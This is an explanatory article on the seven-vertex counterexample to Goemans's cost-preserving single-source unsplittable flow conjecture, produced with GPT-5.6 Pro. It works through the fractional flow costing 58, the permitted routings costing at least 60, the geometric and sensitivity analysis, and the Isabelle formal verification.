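# The counterexample to the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture found with GPT-5.6 Pro

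## The routing problem, the 1999 theorem and the conjecture about cost

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is a disproved claim in combinatorial optimization, the part of mathematics that looks for the best of a finite number of arrangements. Michel Goemans, a mathematician at MIT, made it around 2000. It concerns the cost of sending goods through a network when each shipment has to stay in one piece. On 22 July 2026 the AI researcher Dmitry Rybin posted a counterexample on X that GPT-5.6 Pro, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had produced in a conversation with him. The counterexample is a network of seven vertices and nine arcs. In this network a plan that divides the shipments costs 58, while every plan that keeps them whole and respects the conjecture's limit on overloading costs at least 60. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed both figures with a proof-checking program in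 *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (2026).

### Flows, loads and costs

A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by one-way connections, called arcs. All flow starts at one vertex, the source. Some of the other vertices are terminals, and each terminal has a demand, the amount that must reach it. Cho and Wein, in *Unsplittable Flows*, describe a shipper who sends apples to one terminal, bananas to a second and oranges to a third over shared routes. The load on an arc is the total amount of all three fruits sent along it. Each arc also has a cost per unit of flow, which can be zero but not negative. An arc with a cost of 2 per unit and a load of 10 adds 20 to the total cost.

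A fractional flow meets every demand but may split it across routes, so half the apples can take one route and half another. An unsplittable routing sends all of each good along a single path, though apples and bananas may take different paths. Practical examples include freight, where spreading one load over several routes is often impractical, and optical networks, where dividing a data stream takes specialized equipment (Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode, 2024, *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs*).

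The notation roughly follows *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of Rybin's network. Write s for the source, t₁, …, tₖ for the terminals and d₁, …, dₖ for their demands. A fractional flow assigns an amount f(i,p) ≥ 0 to each path p from s to tᵢ, and the amounts for each tᵢ add up to dᵢ. The load x(a) on an arc a is the sum of f(i,p) over all terminals and all paths that contain a. If c(a) is the cost per unit on a, the flow costs Σ c(a)·x(a), summed over all arcs. An unsplittable routing is a fractional flow in which each terminal receives its full demand along one path.

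A planner can find the cheapest fractional flow by solving a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even at large sizes. Unsplittable routings are much harder to find. If the arcs have capacities, merely deciding whether any unsplittable routing fits within them is NP-hard, as Swamy, Traub and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants*, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard even with two parallel arcs. Suppose both arcs run from the source to the same place, each has capacity 6, and the demands there are 5, 4 and 3. The demands total 12, so a fractional flow fills both arcs exactly, but no unsplittable routing fits because no selection from 5, 4 and 3 adds up to 6. Deciding whether any given list of demands can be divided evenly in this way is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard.

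Planners therefore often compute a good fractional flow first and then convert it into an unsplittable routing. The conversion can push more flow onto some arcs and raise the total cost. The 1999 theorem limits the increase in flow. Goemans conjectured that the same limit could be achieved without raising the total cost.

### The theorem and the conjecture

Let D be the largest single demand. According to both statements, for any fractional flow with loads x(a), there is an unsplittable routing with loads y(a) that meets certain conditions.

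| | Load on every arc a | Total cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem | y(a) ≤ x(a) + D | no condition | proved in 1999 |
| Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture | y(a) ≤ x(a) + D | Σ c(a)·y(a) ≤ Σ c(a)·x(a) | false |

Here D is the allowance, the most by which a routing's load on any arc may exceed the fractional load. An unsplittable routing is permitted if it stays within the allowance on every arc. By the theorem, a permitted routing always exists. The conjecture added that, whatever the costs on the arcs, at least one permitted routing costs no more than the fractional flow, though which one may depend on the costs.

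The conjecture is false, but the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem still holds. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Rybin's network has permitted routings, as the theorem requires, but all of them cost more than the conjecture allows.

Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999) proved the theorem in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* by giving an algorithm. It starts from a fractional flow without cycles and moves the terminals step by step back towards the source. When an arc into a terminal's current position carries at least that terminal's demand, the algorithm can subtract the demand from the arc's flow and move the terminal to the arc's starting point. Once all terminals have reached the source, the arcs each one crossed form its path.

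Sometimes no terminal can move because each terminal's demand arrives over several arcs, none of which carries all of it. The algorithm then looks for a closed loop that follows some arcs forwards and others backwards. It lowers the flow on the forward arcs and raises it by the same amount on the backward ones, so every terminal stays supplied. It stops when a forward arc runs empty or a backward arc carries exactly the demand of a terminal at its end. The load stays bounded because an arc gains flow only after the network beyond it has shrunk to a single onward path, and after that at most one more terminal crosses it. The terminals that crossed earlier fit within the original load, and the last one adds at most D. A closer count shows that the excess is strictly less than D.

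Dinitz and colleagues also showed that no smaller allowance works in general. In one of their instances, four terminals have demand 0.75 and only one path each, and each path uses a different arc out of the source. A fifth terminal has demand 1 and can use any of these four arcs. The fractional flow sends a quarter of the fifth terminal's demand over each arc, so each carries 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An unsplittable routing must send the whole demand over one arc, which then carries 1.75, an excess of 0.75 where D is 1. With q arcs and q small terminals of demand 1 − 1/q, the excess is 1 − 1/q, which approaches D as q grows.

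The algorithm does not use arc costs. It chooses which arcs gain flow based on the shape of the network, so it may add flow to expensive ones. Skutella (2002), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, built an instance with six shipments in which the fractional flow costs 2ε, for arbitrarily small ε > 0, and every routing the algorithm can return costs at least 1. The ratio between the two costs therefore has no upper limit. The instance does not rule out a cheap permitted routing that the algorithm cannot return, and the conjecture was about the best permitted routing, whichever method finds it.

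### Why the conjecture looked plausible

The conjecture is easy to prove when there is only one terminal. Suppose the demand is 10 and two arcs run from the source to the terminal, one costing 1 per unit and the other 3. A fractional flow that sends 5 units over each arc costs 5·1 + 5·3 = 20. An unsplittable routing sends all 10 units over one arc, which costs 10 on the first arc or 30 on the second. These average to 20, the fractional cost, so at least one routing costs no more than the fractional flow. The same argument works for any arc costs. The routing also stays within the load limit, since each arc may carry 5 + 10 = 15 units and the routing puts at most 10 on it.

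An uneven split changes only the weights. If 7 units take the cheap arc and 3 take the expensive one, the fractional cost is 7 + 9 = 16, which equals 0.7·10 + 0.3·30.

For cost, the same reasoning works with many terminals. Suppose we choose one path at random for each terminal, with probability equal to the share of its demand that the fractional flow sends along that path. The expected load on each arc is then its fractional load, and the expected cost is the fractional cost, so at least one choice of paths costs no more than the fractional flow. Sending each demand along its lowest-cost path also achieves this, without randomness. But if those paths all run through the same few arcs, the loads there may go far over the limit, and the averaging argument does not rule out such overloads.

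One can often choose a better average than the one independent draws give. Suppose two terminals each have a demand of 10. Each has a direct arc from the source at a cost of 1 per unit, and both can also be reached at no cost through one shared arc. The fractional flow sends 4 units to each terminal through the shared arc and 6 over each direct arc, at a total cost of 12. The shared arc has a fractional load of 8, so its limit is 18, and routing both full demands through it would exceed that limit with a load of 20. Independent draws would choose this forbidden routing 16 per cent of the time (0.4·0.4). A different mixture avoids it by giving a weight of 0.4 to the routing in which only the first terminal uses the shared arc, 0.4 to the one in which only the second does, and 0.2 to the one in which neither does. All three routings are permitted, and the average loads are still 8 on the shared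 arc and 6 on each direct arc. The routings cost 10, 10 and 20, with a weighted average of 12, so the first two cost less than the fractional flow.

Martens, Salazar and Skutella, in *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows* (2007), stated the conjecture in an equivalent form, that such a mixture always exists. In their terms, every fractional flow is a convex combination (a weighted average) of unsplittable routings that stay within the allowance. One direction follows from the argument above, since a weighted average of costs cannot be lower than all of them. For the other direction, each plan can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its loads on the arcs. The weighted averages of permitted routings then form a region with flat sides. If the fractional flow lies outside this region, a flat surface separates the two, and the tilt of that surface gives arc costs at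 which the fractional flow is cheaper than every permitted routing. The conjecture can therefore fail only where every weighted average that equals the fractional flow includes a routing that overloads an arc, as happens in Rybin's network, which has three terminals.

### Origin, name and age

Kleinberg introduced and named the problem in *Single-source unsplittable flow* (1996), generalizing the older question of whether a source can be connected to several terminals by paths that share no edge. He also gave the first method with a fixed guarantee. If every arc can hold the largest demand and a fractional flow fits the capacities, his routing puts at most 16 times its capacity on any arc. Kolliopoulos and Stein reduced the factor to about 3.23, and the theorem of Dinitz and colleagues reduced it to 2. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1998) first presented their result, under the same title, at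 FOCS, a yearly conference on theoretical computer science.

Skutella reported the conjecture in the closing remarks of his own article, citing a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000. The conjecture did not appear in the 1999 paper by Dinitz, Garg and Goemans. Skutella thanked Goemans for motivating the research by pointing it out. The journal received Skutella's manuscript in August 2000. Ge and colleagues cite a later paper, by Salazar and Skutella (2009), for the same origin and date.

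Specialists have mostly called the conjecture about cost "Goemans's conjecture". That name is more accurate, because Dinitz and Garg helped prove the theorem but the sources credit the conjecture to Goemans alone. Rybin called it the "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture" in his request to GPT-5.6 Pro, and news reports took the name from there.

The conjecture stood for about 26 and a half years, from January 2000 to July 2026. Headlines rounded this up to 30 years (Nikitas 2026, *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*) or nearly 30 (PCWPlus, *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést*), but it is Kleinberg's problem that is 30 years old. In October 2025, Swamy and colleagues still listed the conjecture as open and thought that proving even a weaker version, with an allowance of some fixed multiple of D, would be a breakthrough.

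### What a cost guarantee would have given

The conjecture was of practical interest for approximation algorithms, which are fast methods with a proven limit on how far their answers fall short of the ideal. Suppose the arcs have capacities, every capacity is at least D, and the planner has a fixed budget. The planner first looks for a fractional flow within the capacities and the budget. If none exists, no unsplittable routing satisfies those limits either, because every unsplittable routing is a fractional flow. If one exists, the theorem converts it into an unsplittable routing whose load on an arc of capacity u is at most u + D. Since D is at most u, no arc carries more than twice its capacity, but the routing's cost may be far over the budget.

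Before the conjecture was disproved, researchers could keep to the budget only by accepting more overload. Kolliopoulos and Stein had a method with a factor of 3 on the loads and a cost of up to twice the budget. Skutella removed the extra cost and kept the factor of 3. In *Minimum-cost single-source 2-splittable flow*, Kolliopoulos (2005) called it an important open question whether a factor of 2 is possible within the budget. Erlebach and Hall had shown that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 without extra cost unless P = NP.

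If Goemans's conjecture had been true and the routing could be found quickly, the answer to the question would have been yes. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023), in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs*, and Swamy and colleagues include the speed requirement in the conjecture. They ask for an algorithm that finds the routing in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The counterexample also disproves their version, since no algorithm can find a routing that does not exist.

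## The seven-vertex network and why every permitted routing costs at least 60

Rybin's network has a source s, three intermediate vertices u, v and w, and three terminals t₁, t₂ and t₃. The demands are 15 at t₁, 10 at t₂ and 15 at t₃, so 40 units leave the source. The largest demand, D, is 15. The network can be drawn with s, u, v and w in a row from left to right and an arc from each to the next. Terminal t₁ is below the row, with arcs from s and v. Terminal t₃ is above the row, with arcs from u and w, and t₂ is above t₃, with arcs from s and w. No arcs cross in this drawing, so the network is planar, as Afrasyab (2026) also noted in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*.

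Each of the nine arcs in the table points from the first vertex in its name to the second. The load limit is the most that a permitted routing may put on the arc, and equals the fractional load plus 15.

| Arc | Cost per unit | Fractional load | Load limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-u | 0 | 24 | 39 |
| u-v | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| v-w | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| s-t₁ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| v-t₁ | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| s-t₂ | 3 | 6 | 21 |
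| w-t₂ | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| u-t₃ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| w-t₃ | 0 | 5 | 20 |

### Two paths to each terminal

Only three arcs have a nonzero cost, and each ends at a terminal. Every terminal has one path that ends with such an arc, called its paid path, and one path of zero-cost arcs, called its free path.

| Terminal | Path | Type | Cost for the full demand | Fractional flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | s, t₁ | paid | 15·2 = 30 | 10 |
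| t₁ | s, u, v, t₁ | free | 0 | 5 |
| t₂ | s, t₂ | paid | 10·3 = 30 | 6 |
| t₂ | s, u, v, w, t₂ | free | 0 | 4 |
| t₃ | s, u, t₃ | paid | 15·2 = 30 | 10 |
| t₃ | s, u, v, w, t₃ | free | 0 | 5 |

There are no other paths. Two arcs enter each terminal, so a path traced backwards from a terminal has two possible first steps. The rest of the path is then fixed, because the only arc into w comes from v, the only arc into v comes from u, and the only arc into u comes from s. No path can pass through one terminal on its way to another, because no arc leaves a terminal.

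A seventh path could allow a routing that costs less than 60 and that the argument had missed. Afrasyab describes such unplanned paths as the central difficulty in building networks of this kind. Wherever two planned paths share a vertex, the beginning of one can join the end of the other to form a new path. In Rybin's network this creates no new paths, because all paths that reach a given vertex among u, v and w take the same route to it.

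Both paths to t₃ begin with the arc s-u, so the 15 units for t₃ cross it whichever path they take. At u, the paid path turns off towards t₃ and the free path continues to v. The paid paths to t₁ and t₂, by contrast, leave the source directly and avoid s-u.

### The fractional flow and its cost of 58

The fractional flow sends 10 units to t₁ on the positive-cost path and 5 on the zero-cost path. It likewise sends 6 and 4 units to t₂, and 10 and 5 to t₃, which meets the demands of 15, 10 and 15.

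The load on each arc is the sum of the flows on the paths that use it. The arc s-u carries 5 units for t₁, 4 for t₂ and all 15 for t₃, a total of 24. The arc u-v carries only the free flow, 5 + 4 + 5 = 14, because the other 10 units for t₃ leave u on a different arc. The arc v-w carries the free flow for t₂ and t₃, 4 + 5 = 9. Each of the other six arcs is on only one path and carries that path's flow.

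The cost comes from the three paid arcs:

2·10 + 3·6 + 2·10 = 20 + 18 + 20 = 58.

The fractional flow has a positive cost even though every terminal has a zero-cost path. The conjecture covers every fractional flow, so the disproof would hold even if no sensible planner would choose this one. But the flow is a sensible choice if the arcs have limited capacity. Ramos and colleagues gave each arc a capacity equal to its fractional load, and under those capacities no fractional flow has a lower cost.

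They did not need that fact for their proof, but a short calculation confirms it. Let a, b and c be the amounts that travel free to t₁, t₂ and t₃. Since t₃ always takes up 15 of the 24 units on s-u, the capacities of the three arcs require

a + b ≤ 9, a + b + c ≤ 14, b + c ≤ 9.

If everything took the paid paths, the cost would be 90. Each unit sent on a free path instead saves 2 for t₁, 3 for t₂ and 2 for t₃, so the total saving is 2a + 3b + 2c. This is the sum of the three left-hand sides, so it is at most 9 + 14 + 9 = 32, and the cost is at least 90 − 32 = 58.

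### The eight unsplittable routings

An unsplittable routing picks one of two paths for each of three terminals, so there are 2·2·2 = 8 routings. A routing is ruled out only if it exceeds the limit on one of the shared arcs, s-u, u-v or v-w. Each of the other six arcs leads into one terminal and carries at most that terminal's demand, which is at most 15. Its limit is 15 plus its fractional load, so no routing exceeds it.

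| Terminals on free paths | Load on s-u (limit 39) | Load on u-v (limit 29) | Load on v-w (limit 24) | Cost | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
| t₁ | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| t₂ | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| t₃ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| t₁ and t₂ | 40 | 25 | 10 | 30 | no, too much on s-u |
| t₁ and t₃ | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 | no, too much on u-v |
| t₂ and t₃ | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 | no, too much on v-w |
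| all three | 40 | 40 | 25 | 0 | no, too much on all three arcs |

Four of the eight routings are permitted, consistent with the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem. The lowest cost among the four is 60, which is 2 more than the cost of the fractional flow. The conjecture required a permitted routing that costs at most 58, and this network has none.

The table proves the lower bound of 60 by listing every case. Ge and colleagues give a shorter argument that also explains why the bound holds. It uses three conflicts, where a conflict is a pair of terminals that cannot both take their free paths in a permitted routing.

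If t₁ and t₂ both use zero-cost routes, their 15 + 10 units cross s-u. The 15 units for t₃ also cross s-u, so the load is 40, which exceeds the limit of 39. If t₁ and t₃ both use zero-cost routes, they put 15 + 15 = 30 units on u-v, where the limit is 29. If t₂ and t₃ both use zero-cost routes, they put 10 + 15 = 25 units on v-w, where the limit is 24. The remaining terminal's flow cannot reduce the load in any of these cases. At most one terminal can therefore use a zero-cost route. The routes for the other two cost at least 30 each, so every permitted routing costs at least 60.

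The conflict between t₁ and t₂ depends on the paid arc to t₃ starting at u. Suppose it started at s instead, with all other numbers unchanged. The fractional load on s-u would fall from 24 to 14, because the 10 paid units for t₃ would no longer cross it, and the limit would fall from 39 to 29. A routing with t₁ and t₂ on their free paths and t₃ on its paid path would put 25 units on s-u, so it would be permitted, and it would cost 30, far less than the fractional flow. In Rybin's network, both paths to t₃ cross s-u, so t₃ puts 15 units there in the fractional flow and in every routing. The limit of 39 therefore leaves 24 units for t₁ and t₂, one less than their combined demand.

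In each row of the table, the three loads and the cost add up to 105, which gives another way to check the entries. One unit sent to t₁ either costs 2 or crosses two shared arcs, and one unit sent to t₂ either costs 3 or crosses three. One unit sent to t₃ either costs 2 and crosses one shared arc or costs nothing and crosses three. Cost and shared load therefore add up to 2 for each unit of t₁'s demand and 3 for each unit of the others, for a total of 2·15 + 3·10 + 3·15 = 105. The fractional flow has the same total, 24 + 14 + 9 + 58 = 105.

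A routing therefore has a low cost exactly when it puts a lot of flow on the shared arcs. The fractional flow puts 47 units on them. A permitted routing may exceed the fractional flow by up to 15 units on each arc, so the limits on the three shared arcs add up to 92. But none of the four permitted routings puts more than 45 units on these arcs, because the demands of 15 and 10 units must each be routed whole and leave much of the 92 unused.

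### Why the fractional flow is not an average of permitted routings

The conflicts explain why permitted routings cost at least 60, but not why a fractional flow that obeys the same limits can cost less. The other form of the conjecture, from *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows*, helps explain this. In that form, the conjecture is that every fractional flow is a weighted average of permitted routings.

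Call the fraction of a terminal's demand that travels free its free share. The free shares are 5/15 = 1/3 for t₁, 4/10 = 2/5 for t₂ and 5/15 = 1/3 for t₃. Now imagine drawing one of the permitted routings at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average flow on every path equals the fractional flow. Each terminal would then have to go free with a probability equal to its free share. In a permitted routing at most one terminal goes free, so these three events never happen together, and their probabilities can add up to at most 1. But the free shares add up to

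1/3 + 2/5 + 1/3 = 5/15 + 6/15 + 5/15 = 16/15.

No such probabilities exist, because the free shares in Rybin's network add up to 16/15, which exceeds the total probability of 1. In the earlier example with two terminals, they added up to 0.8, so a suitable mixture was possible.

The excess is small enough that a mixture can account for it by using forbidden routings with a probability of only 1/30. Let p be the combined probability of the forbidden routings. At most three terminals go free in a forbidden routing and at most one in a permitted routing, so the average number of free terminals is at most 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. This must reach 16/15, so p is at least 1/30. One mixture that attains this minimum sends all three terminals free with probability 1/30, only t₁ with probability 9/30, only t₂ with probability 11/30 and only t₃ with probability 9/30. Each terminal then has the required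 free share, and the average cost is (29/30)·60 + (1/30)·0 = 58. This calculation is not part of the published proofs, but it shows how the fractional flow gets below 60, since the flow corresponds to a mixture that breaks the load limits one time in thirty, at zero cost.

### The same argument as geometry

The choice of paths in an unsplittable routing can be written as three numbers y₁, y₂ and y₃, where yᵢ is 1 if tᵢ goes free and 0 if it pays. Ge and colleagues write the limits on the shared arcs in terms of these numbers. In Rybin's network they become

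| Arc | Condition on a permitted choice |
|---|---|
| s-u | 15y₁ + 10y₂ ≤ 24 |
| u-v | 15y₁ + 10y₂ + 15y₃ ≤ 29 |
| v-w | 10y₂ + 15y₃ ≤ 24 |

The condition for s-u leaves out the 15 units for t₃ because they appear on both sides. The eight choices are the corners of a unit cube. The conditions rule out the four corners where at least two coordinates equal 1. The permitted corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and all satisfy y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1.

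The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three points that do not lie on a line it is a filled triangle. For the four permitted corners it is a solid with four triangular faces. Three lie along the sides of the cube, and the fourth is a sloping face where y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1. This sum is at most 1 at every permitted corner, so the same is true of any weighted average, and no point of the hull lies beyond the sloping face.

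The fractional flow corresponds to the point (1/3, 2/5, 1/3), whose coordinates are the free shares. This point easily satisfies all three load conditions. On u-v, for example, the left-hand side is 5 + 4 + 5 = 14, well below 29. But its coordinates sum to 16/15, so it lies just outside the hull. The region that the load conditions allow for divided shipments is therefore larger than the hull, which contains only averages of permitted undivided shipments.

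We can derive costs that break the conjecture from a flat surface that separates the fractional flow from the hull. Such a surface gives each coordinate a weight so that the weighted sum is larger at the fractional flow than anywhere in the hull. Equal weights work here, since the coordinates sum to 16/15 at the fractional flow and to at most 1 in the hull.

Suppose the cost of sending a terminal's full demand along its paid path is proportional to the terminal's weight. The weighted sum then measures how much a plan saves compared with sending all demand along the paid paths. The fractional flow saves more than any permitted routing, so it costs less. With equal weights, sending the full demand along each of the three paid paths must cost the same amount, K. The fractional flow costs K·(3 − 16/15), or 29K/15, and a permitted routing costs at least 2K, so any positive K produces a counterexample.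 The unit costs are K/15, K/10 and K/15. The smallest K that makes them whole numbers is 30, which gives the costs 2, 3 and 2 in Rybin's network.

Ge and colleagues proved that requiring nonnegative arc costs never prevents a counterexample on this network, even if the separating surface has a negative weight. A terminal can always move from its free path to its paid path without breaking a limit, because the move lowers the load on shared arcs and the paid arc has room for the full demand. Replacing any negative weight with zero therefore still separates the fractional flow from the hull.

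If the point for a fractional flow lies inside the hull, then by the averaging argument some permitted routing costs no more than the flow, whatever the arc costs are. A counterexample on this network therefore requires a fractional flow whose point lies outside the hull.

### Why two conflicts are not enough

Afrasyab describes the mechanism as a triangle. Each terminal is a point, and a line joins any two terminals that conflict. A permitted choice of free paths is a set of points with no lines between them, called a stable set. In Rybin's network all three lines are present, so a stable set contains at most one point.

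The triangle matters because no single conflict puts the fractional flow outside the hull. The free shares add up to 11/15 for t₁ and t₂, 10/15 for t₁ and t₃, and 11/15 for t₂ and t₃. Each sum is below 1, so a suitable mixture exists for any one pair considered alone.

A conflict between t₁ and t₂ on s-u means that their combined demand of 25 exceeds their combined free flow by more than 15, so their combined free flow is less than 10. The smaller of the two demands is t₂'s, which is 10, so their free shares would add up to less than 1 even if all the free flow went to t₂. Ge and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to every conflicting pair on this network.

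Two conflicts do not help either. Suppose that t₁ and t₃ could both go free, while t₂ remained in conflict with each of them. The following mixture would then have the required free shares:

| Terminals on free paths | Weight |
|---|---|
| t₁ and t₃ | 1/3 |
| t₂ | 2/5 |
| none | 4/15 |

The weights add up to 1 because t₁ and t₃ now share the same third of the probability. In the triangle they cannot share, and each terminal needs its own part of the probability. The condition on all three terminals, y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1, is therefore stronger than the three conditions on pairs. At the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), for example, each pair of coordinates adds up to exactly 1, but all three add up to 3/2.

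The free flow has to be small for the triangle's conflicts to exist, since a higher fractional load would raise the limits on the shared arcs. But the free shares also have to add up to more than 1. The smaller demand at t₂ makes it possible to meet both requirements. The free flow on u-v is 14 units, so if all three demands were 15, the free shares would total only 14/15. Because the demand at t₂ is 10, its 4 units count for 6/15 instead of 4/15, and the total rises to 16/15.

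If all demands were 15, no other division of the free flow would make this network a counterexample. For t₁ and t₃ to conflict on u-v, the total free flow would have to be less than 15, and the free shares would then always add up to less than 1.

### What happens when one number changes

In each conflict in Rybin's network, the load exceeds the arc's limit by one unit: 40 against 39, 30 against 29 and 25 against 24. A load equal to the limit is permitted, so raising the allowance from 15 to 16 would remove all three conflicts.

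The free flow to t₂ best shows how narrow the margins are, because it crosses all three shared arcs. The table shows what happens when one unit for t₂ moves from one path to the other and everything else stays the same. Ge and colleagues do not work through these cases, but the calculation is the same as before.

| Free flow to t₂ | Limits on s-u, u-v and v-w | Conflicts | Sum of free shares | Cost of fractional flow | Cheapest permitted routing |
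|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38, 28, 23 | all three | 29/30 | 61 | 60 |
| 4 | 39, 29, 24 | all three | 16/15 | 58 | 60 |
| 5 | 40, 30, 25 | none | 7/6 | 55 | 30 |

With 5 units on the free path, the fractional load on every shared arc rises by 1, and so does every limit. Any two terminals can now use their free paths, and routing the third costs 30. The fractional flow costs 55, so the conjecture holds easily in this case.

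With 3 units on the free path to t₂, the limits fall and the conflicts become stronger, so permitted routings still cost at least 60. But the fractional flow now sends 7 units to t₂ along the paid path and costs 20 + 21 + 20 = 61. Its free shares add up to 29/30, so it lies inside the hull. It is a mixture of the three permitted routings in which one terminal uses its free path, with weights 1/3, 3/10 and 1/3, and the one in which all terminals use paid paths, with weight 1/30.

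If b is the free flow to t₂, the conflicts require b < 5. The fractional flow costs 70 − 3b, which is below 60 only if b > 10/3. The counterexample therefore works for any b between 10/3 and 5, and 4 is the only whole number in that range. A value just below 5 would increase the difference in cost from 2 to almost 5.

Changing a demand can also break the counterexample. Suppose that t₁ needs 14 units instead of 15 and that the fractional flow sends one unit less along t₁'s paid path. D is still 15 because of t₃, and the shared arcs keep their loads and limits. If t₁ and t₂ both take their free paths, the load on s-u is now 14 + 10 + 15 = 39, which is exactly the limit. If t₁ and t₃ do so, the load on u-v is 29, also exactly the limit. Only t₂ and t₃ still cannot both take their free paths. The cheapest permitted routings therefore cost 30, while the fractional flow costs 18 + 18 + 20 = 56.

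Changing a cost leaves all three conflicts in place, because they do not depend on costs. If the arc s-t₂ costs 2 per unit instead of 3, the fractional flow costs 20 + 12 + 20 = 52. The full demand of t₂ then costs only 20 on its paid path, so the routing in which only t₁ uses its free path costs 20 + 30 = 50. These costs therefore satisfy the conjecture's condition, although the fractional flow still lies outside the hull and the original costs of 2, 3 and 2 still break the conjecture. Ge and colleagues combined the requirements on demands and flows into an exact test for when suitable costs exist on this network.

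## How the counterexample was checked

Rybin's network has only eight unsplittable routings, so a reader with a pencil can check the arithmetic in a few minutes. But a proposed counterexample can fail even when all its sums are right. To disprove the conjecture, a check has to establish that:

- the demands are positive and no arc cost is negative, as the conjecture assumes;
- the fractional flow uses only paths in the network and delivers each demand in full;
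- the list of paths to each terminal is complete;
- every unsplittable routing within the allowance costs more than the fractional flow, by exact arithmetic;
- the refuted statement is the conjecture itself, and not a stronger claim that resembles it.

The path list is easy to get wrong. Ge and colleagues report that earlier candidates in the same GPT-5.6 Pro conversation failed because they missed some paths. GPT-5.6 Pro had designed small pieces of network, each meant to create one conflict, and joined them. The joined networks contained paths outside the design, and the cost gap disappeared once the routings along those paths were counted.

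In the same way, a single extra arc would stop Rybin's network from being a counterexample. Suppose a zero-cost arc ran from s to w and carried no fractional flow. Its limit would be 0 + 15 = 15, just enough for the demand of t₃. If this arc supplied t₃, t₁ and t₂ could both take their zero-cost paths, putting 25 units on s-u, 25 on u-v and 10 on v-w, within the limits of 39, 29 and 24. The whole routing would then cost nothing, but a check that overlooked the arc would still give a minimum cost of 60.

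### The proof in Isabelle

Ramos and colleagues checked the network with Isabelle, a proof assistant in which the user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Automatic tools can find the routine steps, but a small core program, the kernel, has to derive every theorem from the definitions and the axioms of the logic. A mistake in the automatic tools therefore cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel is faulty too. The proof is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle proofs. The entry's web page is dated 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's post, and the PDF is dated 7 August.

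The entry begins with a general model of flow along paths. Each instance specifies the demand and available paths for each terminal, the arcs in each path, and the capacity and unit cost of each arc.

| Name in the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| well-formed-instance | Every demand is positive, every terminal has at least one path, and no capacity or cost is negative. |
| fractional-feasible | The instance is well formed. The amounts on the paths are not negative and add up to each demand, only open paths carry flow, and no load exceeds its arc's capacity. |
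| unsplittable-routing | Each terminal has one path, which is open to it. |
| weak-dgg-rounding | An unsplittable routing whose load on every arc is at most the fractional load plus D, and which costs no more than the fractional flow. |
| strict-dgg-rounding | The same, except that every load is strictly less than the fractional load plus D. |
| dgg-counterexample | The instance is well formed, the fractional flow is feasible, and no weak-dgg-rounding exists. |

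The Isabelle model represents an unsplittable routing as a function from terminals to paths, so each terminal receives its demand along exactly one path. Loads and costs are finite sums of real numbers, which Isabelle handles symbolically, without rounding.

Ramos and colleagues define the graph by listing its seven vertices and nine arcs and giving each arc a start and an end. They define a path as a list of arcs in which each arc starts where the previous one ended. The list can be any length and can visit a vertex more than once, so the definition does not exclude routes that are long or contain cycles.

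They then prove that a list of arcs leads from s to a terminal if and only if it is that terminal's free path or its paid path. The proof works backwards through the network. No arc leaves a terminal, so the only path that starts at one is the empty list. Three paths start at w: the empty list, the arc to t₂ and the arc to t₃. Five paths start at v: the empty list, the arc to t₁, and the arc to w followed by any of the three paths from w. The same step gives seven paths from u and ten from s. Of the ten paths from s, one is empty, one ends at each of u, v and w, and two end at each terminal.

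The PDF omits the proofs, but they are in the source file, *Theory Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, and most are only a few lines long. Isabelle calculates the fractional load on each of the nine arcs and confirms that it equals the arc's capacity. The cost of 58 follows by substitution.

The lower bound follows from two lemmas. The first states that every routing costs 30 times the number of terminals on paid paths, whether or not it respects the load limits. The second states that a routing within the limits has at least two terminals on paid paths, so it costs at least 60. The proof of the second lemma goes through the eight possible routings and needs only the limits on the three shared arcs. Every routing with fewer than two terminals on paid paths violates one of these limits, for example by requiring 40 ≤ 39.

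A routing with both properties that the conjecture promises would cost at least 60, because it respects the limits, and at most 58, because it costs no more than the fractional flow. No such routing can exist, so the conjecture is false.

### Strict limits and capacities

A counterexample to one form of the load limit might not refute another. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that the excess load can always be kept strictly below D, so one could read the conjecture as requiring this too. The strict reading is easier to refute because fewer routings satisfy it.

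If t₁ needs 14 units instead of 15, Rybin's network refutes only the strict form of the conjecture, in which loads must stay below their limits. Under that form, all three conflicts remain, and the cheapest permitted routing costs 28 + 30 = 58, more than the fractional cost of 56. If a load may equal its limit, two of the conflicts disappear and the cheapest permitted routings cost 30, which is below the fractional cost.

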